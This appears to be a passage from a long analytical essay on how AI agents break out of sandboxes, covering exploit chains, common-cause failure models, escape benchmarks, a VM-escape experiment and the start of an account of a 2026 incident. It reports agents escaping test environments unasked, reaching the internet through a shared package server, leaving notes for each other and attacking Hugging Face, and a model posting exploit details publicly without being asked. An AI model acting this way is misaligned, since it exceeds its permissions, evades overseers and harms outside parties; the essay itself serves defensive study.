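The Linux kernel's developers had long tended to avoid CVE identifiers, which they thought outsiders often assigned for bad reasons. In 2024 they began assigning the identifiers themselves and added a policy for this to the kernel's documentation. According to the current version, on the documentation's *CVEs* page, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. The team is therefore deliberately overcautious and assigns a CVE to any bug fix that it identifies as a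 possible security issue.

This makes it less likely that an important fix will go unlabelled, but it also makes the label less informative, because many of the CVEs are irrelevant to any one system and the developers leave each user to work out which ones apply. They normally assign an identifier only after a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, so a list of CVEs gives little warning of unfixed flaws. They also expect to leave some relevant fixes unlabelled. They advise users to install every released change rather than select individual ones. An operator who does this doesn't need to guess which small bug might become part of a chain, but has to update the host's kernel often, with the restarts this involves.

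### How minor are the links?

Many published chains contain at least one serious flaw. In the attacks on VMware that became public in 2025, every link scored High or Critical for severity. Carlini and colleagues describe a case in the FreeBSD operating system that combined a serious flaw with a lesser one. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw that let anyone on the internet take over a server that shared files in a certain way. The attacker had to know certain details about the server to exploit it, and the model discovered that some servers would reveal most of these to anyone who asked.

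That leak was minor, but the takeover flaw was serious. Without the leak, the attacker could in principle have succeeded by guessing, which would have taken up to four billion tries. An operator could have stopped the attack by dealing with the serious flaw alone.

The Linux kernel chains are harder to classify because Carlini and colleagues don't score the individual links. A flaw that reveals a memory address could easily be considered minor, but it's hard to call a flaw minor if it lets an ordinary user write to the kernel's memory.

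Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers the most direct support for the idea that minor flaws are enough. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It reports that Mythos Preview could combine low-severity bugs that usually "sit invisible in a backlog" into a single, more serious attack. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs but did not combine them.

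Cloudflare doesn't say how many such chains there were, how the links scored or whether any chain led out of a sandbox. Seven of the nine container escape exploits that Reeves and colleagues examined relied on a single CVE, which suggests that Cloudflare's remark that a real attack rarely uses only one bug doesn't hold for containers.

Published scores may still overstate how serious each flaw in a chain seemed before the chain was demonstrated. Under FIRST's rule, analysts count the damage they are confident an attacker can do, and a working exploit gives them that confidence. A flaw that scores High after researchers have used it in a chain might have scored lower a month earlier, when the operator was deciding what to fix. The OpenBSD pair is still the clearest of these cases of individually harmless flaws causing harm together, and it produced only a crash.

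## When do several layers of defence fail together?

A sandbox built for defence in depth might have a system-call filter, a container, a virtual machine around the container, a firewall and access checks on each outside service, so that one failure does not expose everything. The case for this design depends on three claims: each layer rarely fails, the layers fail independently, and an attacker who has to get through all of them will give up or be noticed first.

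Suppose that each of five layers fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail against the same attack is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. Five rather weak layers then seem to provide strong protection.

Engineers who design industrial safety systems distrust this kind of multiplication. Many instead use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model assumes that a fraction, beta, of each component's failures comes from a cause that makes all the components fail at once.

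If each of the five layers fails in 10% of attacks and beta, the fraction of those failures due to a shared cause, is a tenth, then the shared cause defeats all five layers in 1% of attacks. Each layer fails for its own reasons in another 9%, but all five do so together in only about six attacks in a million. The total is therefore about one in 100, a thousand times the rate for independent layers.

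| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

With a shared cause, adding layers after the third does almost nothing. An operator would gain much more by reducing beta.

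The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist that gives betas between 0.5% and 10%. Even at 0.5%, five layers would fail together about once in 2,000 attacks. These values are for accidental failures of industrial equipment, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that the checklist's scores seem a bit arbitrary even there. The right value for a sandbox could be well outside that range. The model is also crude, because a real shared cause might defeat only three of the five layers.

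### Does each layer rarely fail?

Showing that a system rarely fails takes a lot of testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that testers need to see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. By the same rule, the same confidence in a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 failure-free uses. The tests also have to resemble real use. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent.

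Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. A program that mishandles one input in a million is very reliable against accidents, but an attacker will look for that one input. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, still defend the use of probability in security because attackers don't fully know the system and its owner doesn't know what the attackers will do. They treat these probabilities as educated guesses that are useful for comparing designs even when they are poor predictions.

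A system may also have layers of defence that don't cover the code under attack. In the FreeBSD case, where a model found a way to take over a file server, Carlini and colleagues report that every protection that would normally have stopped such an attack happened not to apply to that part of the code. They write that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the source, and that they noticed the gap only because the model tried to exploit the flaw.

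### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption concerns N-version programming, a technique for making software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This helps most if different teams make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the wing flaps and slats of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using two to control signals around Gothenburg.

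In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

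Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99% confidence.

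Programs from both universities shared the common mistakes, so the mistakes did not come from one university's teaching. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

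The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. But they also cited earlier signs of the same problem, including a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

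Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. Layers of a sandbox are not versions of one program, but they probably also add protection on average without guaranteeing it for a particular combination.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

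In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain how separately written programs can fail together even if their programmers don't influence one another. Some inputs are harder than others. The difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen program will get it wrong. For any one input, the programs fail independently, so if its difficulty is 0.7, the probability that two programs both fail on it is 0.7 times 0.7, or 0.49.

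But nobody knows which input will come next. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is:

average difficulty squared + variance of the difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a 0.0034% chance that both fail together, but the model gives 0.37%, which is about 110 times as high. Adding the second program therefore prevents only a little over a third of the failures.

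Layers can also fail together because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that nine attackers in ten get past any given layer 1% of the time, while the tenth, who is highly skilled, does so 90% of the time. On average, each layer still fails against about one attack in ten. But all five layers fail against about one attack in 17, and nearly all of those attacks come from the skilled attacker. A capable model can therefore be a common cause of failure even if the layers have no parts in common.

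Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. The chance that programs A and B both fail becomes:

A's average difficulty × B's average difficulty + covariance

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each method is strong where the other is weak, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, but they thought that different methods would at least reduce the overlap in hard inputs.

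Littlewood and Strigini apply this to security, using the example of two intrusion detectors. The two best detectors are not necessarily the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. Designers should measure each detector against each type of attack. More generally, they should make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

The sandbox software gVisor provides some independence between layers, since its substitute kernel shares no code with the host's. But both kernels implement the same Linux interface, and the Knight and Leveson result suggests that their programmers may have misunderstood the same parts of it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment again with writing many versions of a program. If one model writes them all, they may well contain the same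 mistakes.

### What the layers of a sandbox have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the components have in common that exposes them all to that cause. Their examples include the same software, staff, procedures and interfaces, and sandboxes have close equivalents.

A container's hidden files, reduced administrator powers and system-call filter all depend on the host's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can disable all three. VMs on the same machine have a similar problem because they share a hypervisor and processor.

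A password or access key that several systems accept can undo the separation between them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, every server adds work. If all the servers have the same flaw, the extra ones add almost no work, and a shared password has the same effect. A shared credential played a part in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

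Many sandboxes may rely on the same supporting service, such as a package server, so an attacker who controls it may be able to affect them all. Littlewood and Strigini describe a set of servers in which someone who compromises one can subvert the whole set. Adding servers to such a set weakens it, because each is another way in.

The same person or configuration file often sets up every layer, so one mistake can weaken several of them. An administrator who wrongly believes that a sandbox has no internet connection may leave out several protections because they seem unnecessary. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner reportedly left Claude models with internet access in this way.

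Chains add another kind of dependence between layers. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the next to fail. A chain is a cascading failure. For example, a hypervisor that nearly always holds against a program confined to a container may do much worse against one that controls the VM's kernel. The beta-factor model leaves out this dependence. Even five layers with nothing in common could fail together far more often than once in 100,000 attacks.

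### Repeated attempts

A one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if an attacker can try many times. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. If attempts are independent, this is 9.5% for 10,000 attempts and 63% for 100,000. At one in 100, the figure when the layers share a cause of failure, 69 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

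AI agents make large numbers of attempts affordable. Mythos Preview's searches for bugs in OpenBSD cost an average of under $20 per run. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $200,000, though an attempt to escape from a sandbox might well cost more.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can work against the attacker. If every attempt relies on the same flaw and the sandbox doesn't have it, they will all fail. But Littlewood and colleagues note that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again under the same conditions until somebody fixes the fault. An exploit that works once will therefore often work on every identical sandbox.

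Attackers do much better when they can build on earlier attempts than when each attempt is independent. Suppose again that each of five layers fails to stop one attempt in ten. An attacker who starts from the beginning after every failure needs 100,000 attempts on average, while one who can keep whatever worked against each layer needs about ten per layer, or 50 in all. The lower figure assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and that nobody changes the layers in the meantime.

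Agents can also avoid duplicating one another's work. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank each program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. They then gave each agent a different file, starting with the most promising, so that hundreds of agents would not all find the same flaw.

### Friction and hard barriers

Whether an attacker gives up depends partly on how a layer works. Some protections add friction, which makes an attack slow and tedious, but a patient attacker can get past them. Others are hard barriers, which deny the attacker something the attack needs.

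Carlini and colleagues expect protections that rely mainly on friction to become "considerably weaker" against attackers who use models, because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. One exploit, which combined several known Linux flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

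They name two kernel protections as hard barriers and say that such protections remain important. KASLR places the kernel at random memory addresses, and W^X prevents any area of memory from being both writable and executable.

Their own results show that KASLR is hard only in a limited sense. In some of the model's successful chains, one flaw revealed the kernel's location in memory and another let the model change the kernel's memory. The model also found a place where the kernel discloses one of its addresses by design. KASLR can stop even a patient attacker who has only one flaw, but for an attacker who has several, getting past it is just another step.

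Hard barriers can also have gaps. Memory-safe programming languages prevent many common errors, but software that runs virtual machines (VMs) must bypass their rules in places to control the hardware. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such place in a VM program that companies were already using. The flaw would let a malicious VM write to the host program's memory. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could easily use this to crash the host, and might conceivably use it in a chain, but Mythos Preview tried and failed to build a working exploit.

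The best evidence in favour of layers is that, in the same tests, the Linux kernel's combined protections held against every attack over a network. What an attacker would need to get past each layer therefore matters. A model can easily supply more time if that is all the attacker needs, but if the attacker needs another flaw, the layer's strength depends on how many suitable flaws are left and how hard they are to find.

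### Time and the chance of detection

A supporter of defence in depth could reply that these calculations treat an attack as a single event, when a real one takes time and leaves traces. Suppose the attacker who needs 50 tries has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm on each. The chance of completing all 50 without an alarm is about 8%. If each try has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of avoiding one throughout rises to about 60%. A layer that only slows the attacker down can therefore be useful, provided somebody responds to the alarm and can stop the agent.

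Layers that slow an attacker down are still worth keeping, but they now delay an attack for less time. If a model takes a few hours over a step that used to take a specialist several weeks, someone who reads the alarm the next morning may be too late. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to install security fixes faster and to automate much of their incident response, with models picking out the alerts that a person needs to see. The alarm system also needs to be separate from the layers it watches, because a monitor that depends on the same kernel or credential can fail along with them.

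## How well do models escape containers and virtual machines in tests?

Calculations with assumed failure rates can show how layers of defence combine, but experiments are needed to measure how often a model gets through a real layer. The first systematic test, in March 2026, put models in containers that each had a well-known weakness. By August, a model had combined several flaws, some previously unknown, to break out of a virtual machine (VM).

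### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks. In each task, a model starts inside a container with a deliberate weakness and succeeds if it reads a file on the virtual machine running the container.

Of the 18 tasks, four concern the software that manages many containers. Eight concern the container runtime and its settings, such as excessive privileges or access to Docker's controls, and two of these use flaws in runc. The other six concern the kernel and include Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe. Ten tasks rely on a flaw with a CVE and eight on a misconfiguration. All the weaknesses were public and had known exploits. Marchand and colleagues left out zero-days because a fixed set of flaws makes it easier to compare models.

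The testers tell the model to escape, but not which weakness the container has. The model can run commands and use the internet, though it has no search tool. Nobody monitors it, and the only limit is on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the first round, nine models each attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 5, and two other experts rated them independently. The three ratings for each task were within two levels of each other. The table shows the first expert's ratings, with run counts for Claude Opus 4.5 calculated from its published success rates.

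| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional | Successful runs by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in 50% and 49% of their runs. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models could often exploit the most direct misconfigurations but did much worse on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

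The scores partly reflect persistence. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27% of its runs. In 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out, often because it had concluded that the task was impossible or had requested proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score on this test therefore doesn't prove that the container could hold the model.

Severity scores were a poor guide to how hard the tasks were or what the flaws could do. One of the two level 4 tasks, which neither of the leading models solved in the first round, uses a Medium-severity flaw (CVSS 5.5) in a file-copying tool. The flaw allows a full escape in this task because software on the host regularly uses the tool to copy files out of the container.

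According to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, every successful breakout used a weakness that was already public. So at that point, the leading models could reliably escape a badly configured container and sometimes an unpatched one, but nobody had shown that they could escape a container with no known flaw.

### Larger budgets

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. This pattern holds for the average over many tasks, but not necessarily for any single task. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that fails to exploit a flaw with one budget might succeed with a larger one. Repeated attempts are cheap, since many runs cost about a dollar.

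The best way to use a token budget depended on the task. On some tasks, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that success required a minimum amount of work. Giving each attempt more tokens helps on these tasks. On other tasks, successful runs varied widely in length, so many separate attempts may work better.

Marchand and colleagues also told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for. With budgets under 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a lot, which suggests that finding the flaw was the main obstacle early in a run. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but hardly changed GPT-5's. Hiding the details of a sandbox may therefore delay some models more than others.

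The agents in these tests were fairly simple. Marchand and colleagues expect that agents with web search, lasting memory or better planning tools might do better.

### Mythos Preview and the revised results

Within two months of the first results, Marchand and colleagues had to revise the paper because a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved all 18 tasks at least once. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their runs.

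The revised paper gives Opus 4.5's success rate as 56% of "samples", its word for runs, but the original results give 49% (44 of 90 runs). The two figures probably measure different things. Solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once would give 56%, and Mythos Preview scored 100% on that measure. If that is what the 56% refers to, the best result rose from 10 tasks to 18 between models released less than five months apart.

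Solving a task at least once in five runs is a generous standard. A model that succeeds in 30% of its runs at a task would still have an 83% chance of meeting that standard. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, so its success rate per run was 84%. The newer models also had up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original budget, so the larger budget may explain some of the improvement.

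In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model damaged the sandbox while trying to exploit it, and the sandbox stopped responding. This also happened in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Some crashes took down the whole VM, usually after an attack on the kernel, while others broke only the container or the software running it. The crashes tended to come early in a run, and Marchand and colleagues think they may explain why success on the harder tasks levelled off even with very large budgets.

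Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if somebody is watching, but a crash is poor evidence that the sandbox would have held, since an agent given a fresh copy of the sandbox could try again more carefully. None of Mythos Preview's failures shows a container that stayed intact and kept the model inside for the whole run.

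### Unplanned ways out

Most of the tasks are built around a single weakness, so the benchmark mainly tests known flaws one at a time. However, while Marchand and colleagues were developing it, models found four unplanned ways out. In two cases, the model logged in to the surrounding VM with default credentials. In the other two, it used a different kernel flaw from the intended one.

One of these unplanned escapes chained two weaknesses. Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW to gain administrator rights inside its container, then used an excessive privilege that the designers had given the container. The model could not have used that privilege without administrator rights. Security specialists had built the environment to test escapes, yet they missed this combination. Both weaknesses were well known, though, and a well-maintained container would have had neither.

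### Chains in the Linux kernel and in web browsers

The best evidence that models can build chains from previously unknown flaws is a set of nearly a dozen Linux kernel exploits that Carlini and colleagues reported a few weeks after the first SandboxEscapeBench results. Each exploit combined two to four flaws that Mythos Preview had found itself.

In one of these chains, the first flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory. The second let the model read a piece of the kernel's data, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released.

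The model started as an ordinary user of the machine, so these were not container escapes, though the same flaws could help an attacker in a container. Nobody outside Anthropic could check most of the chains at the time, because many of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of the exploits so that they can later prove they already had them. When Anthropic announced the model, it said the developers had patched the flaws in one of the kernel chains.

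Web browsers are a closer parallel to an agent's sandbox. A browser runs code from websites in its own sandbox, and the operating system adds a second one around it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both sandboxes. In another case, people worked with the model to extend an exploit into a chain that led from a web page to the operating system's kernel.

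A more systematic browser test shows how much such results depend on which flaws are available. Carlini and colleagues gave models known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have taken over a user's computer. Most of the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. Without those two, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress.

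Researchers also tested a sandbox that Anthropic was using for a model. They asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a container with no internet access and send a message to a colleague, Sam Bowman, who then received an email from it. According to Understanding AI, the model reached the internet with a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit", then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked. The model therefore escaped a real sandbox through a chain of steps, but the account doesn't say what they were, so we can't tell whether the weaknesses looked minor beforehand.

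### An ordinary VM, updated after each attack

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a VM as the minimum. An experiment published in August 2026 suggests an ordinary VM may not be enough either.

In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, a tester at the security firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a VM and read a file on the host. The VM was the kind the tester would normally use as a sandbox. It ran on QEMU and KVM, the Linux kernel's built-in hypervisor, on a work computer with Debian 12, an older version of a widely used Linux distribution. After each successful or nearly successful attack, the tester updated the software and let the agent try again.

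| Round | State of the target | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester's usual setup | One flaw in the host's kernel, disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host froze |
| 2 | The newest kernel offered for Debian 12 | Two flaws in a networking library, both already fixed by its developers but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
| 3 | Also the newest QEMU and networking library, with unneeded features removed | Three previously unknown flaws, and one that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not | Escape |

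In the first round, the host froze after about an hour. The agent had written its own exploit for a recently disclosed flaw that had no public exploit. This fits an earlier finding, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Trail of Bits counts the first round as an escape and has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work. But the exploit crashed the machine without reaching the file, so strictly speaking the experiment produced one near miss and two escapes.

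In the second round, the agent used two flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Both were in the library that gives VMs their network connection. One had a CVE but was still present in Debian 12, and the library's developers had fixed the other without assigning a CVE. By combining them, the agent could read and change the host's memory, and Trail of Bits calls the escape trivial from that point. The tester had installed every available update and had never heard of the library.

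For the third round, the tester built QEMU and the library from their newest source code and left out features that the VM didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches. It found a print server with a known flaw on the host, but the host's access rules stopped it from reaching the file that way. It also tried to read the host's memory through weaknesses in the processor, but this was too unreliable. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new flaws, and built an escape from four of them. One was in QEMU, one was in the networking library and two were in the kernel's code for running VMs.

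The agent also found four flaws that it didn't use in the final chain. Access rules made the one in the print server useless. Another was in code for drawing the VM's screen, which the tester had turned off. A third was less reliable than the alternatives, and the fourth seemed to offer little more than a way to crash the VM. Ordinary precautions had blocked two of the eight flaws, but the agent could still escape using the others.

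The tester also ran the agent against Firecracker, Amazon's microVM. The agent froze the host using kernel flaws already fixed in the newest version of Linux, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" and says the agent might have succeeded with more time.

One tester ran this test on one machine, and the conditions favored the agent. The tester had turned off the kernel's protections against processor leaks, which a default installation would have had on, though the agent failed to exploit their absence. Debian 12 also receives some fixes late, which is why one of the flaws in the final chain was still present.

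In a larger departure from normal use, the agent ran on the host and logged in to the VM to do its work. The tester chose this setup because failed attacks were likely to crash the VM, and planned to check any finished exploit for cheating. The setup could have let the agent inspect the host's software and settings directly, while an agent confined to the VM would have had to work them out from inside. Trail of Bits doesn't say how much the agent relied on any such access. Nobody was trying to stop the agent, and when it froze the host, the tester restarted the machine so the agent could continue.

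The result is still meaningful because the exploits attacked the boundary between the VM and the host, but these advantages probably made the escapes faster and more likely. An agent would have a harder task if it started inside a VM on a fully updated host with nobody to restart the machine, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder.

### Breaking into a hardened network

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for newer models on a different kind of test, the cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network built by experts, in which a model starts with some access and tries to take over the rest. The institute says the vulnerabilities in its earlier ranges formed a planned sequence for the model to follow. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

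Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the institute spent five months building and securing Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

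Some of the test conditions again favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The designers set up this network for the models to attack, so compromising it was not a sandbox escape. Everything the models took over was inside the range, and the task did not include breaking through whatever separated the range from the institute's other systems or the internet.

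Attacking a company network and escaping a virtual machine also require only partly overlapping skills. A company network has many machines, accounts and services, and an attacker who steals one password may be able to use it on the next machine. A hypervisor has no accounts or passwords to steal, so an agent in a VM with no network connection would have to find flaws in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor. But if a sandbox lets the agent use a package server or another supporting service, the agent is already connected to a network, and the Zero Energy result is a warning about what might happen after the agent takes over the first service.

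The AI Security Institute also had models look for flaws in a live system, its own platform. Several models found serious flaws that nobody had known about, including misconfigurations and weak access controls. The most capable models combined several flaws to move between systems and reach data they had no permission to see. However, an engineer who knew the code checked the flaws that models had reported from reading it, and found that many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice.

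Newer models still fail at many real targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on 226 challenges that use current hardware and software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category.

### Single known flaws and chains

The best models can now exploit single known flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit every one in SandboxEscapeBench, so an operator has to assume that such a model can escape a container through any public flaw or common misconfiguration. Fixing that weakness blocks the escape route it provides.

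Chains of flaws matter once an operator has installed updates. In the Trail of Bits experiment, the agent used one flaw in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. We would expect this pattern if the agent took the easiest available route and each update removed it, but three rounds on one machine are too few to establish a rule. Updating slowed the attack from about one hour of work in the first round to about 12 in the third, but the agent still escaped.

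Operators could not have used severity scores to foresee most of the links in these chains. The two successful escapes used six flaws, and Trail of Bits mentions a CVE for only one of them. Three of the others were unknown, and developers had fixed the remaining two without recognising them as security problems. An operator who installed every labelled security fix on the day it came out would still have missed five of the six.

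It is less clear that the flaws in the chain were minor in their effects. One of the two unlabelled fixes was for the kernel flaw that let the agent change part of the host's memory in the third round. Anyone who understood this flaw would have considered it serious, but it looked unimportant because nobody had worked out its consequences. Trail of Bits also doesn't report whether the agent needed all four flaws to escape or used some of them to make the exploit more reliable.

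This suggests that the main danger comes from flaws that people have misjudged or not yet found, more than from flaws that are truly weak. An operator would have to fix nearly everything if models could regularly build escapes from weak flaws alone, but if most chains need at least one powerful flaw, it would help a great deal to find and remove the powerful ones, including those whose fixes developers labelled as ordinary.

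None of these tests measures how often a chain succeeds against a well-maintained sandbox. The one success in the third round came on the first try, which is compatible with a true success rate of only 5%. The network result is much stronger evidence of a high success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy 12 times in a row, which would have had only about a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were 78%.

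The failed attack on Firecracker is also only weak evidence that it is stronger, since an agent that escaped 95% of the time would still fail one attempt in twenty. The best reason to think it is stronger is still its small number of simulated devices.

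## How did agents get out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026?

In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment while OpenAI was measuring how well they could exploit specified flaws in ordinary software. Nobody had told them to break out. They found flaws in the server that supplied their software packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

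The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do much of the reading, and they warn that its analysis was often unreliable.

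### The test environment

Each agent worked in its own container inside a VM. It had a shell and could install packages, but network rules kept it from contacting the internet directly. The packages came from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement to limit outside connections while still letting agents install what they needed. Some other workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache.

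Many workloads logged in to the package server with the same credential. Lampson's transitivity rule also covered the server, because confined programs called it and it was less restricted than they were.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. According to METR, the instructions made clear that any other approach would count as a failure.

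OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also ran without the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

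### From the first notes to the July repair

The agents began leaving notes during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file on the server.

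Four days later, an agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13 on, other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board on the server. The shared credential let them write to the server's storage, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

By May 26, agents were using a flaw in the server to make it contact the internet for them. They relied partly on information from the message board.

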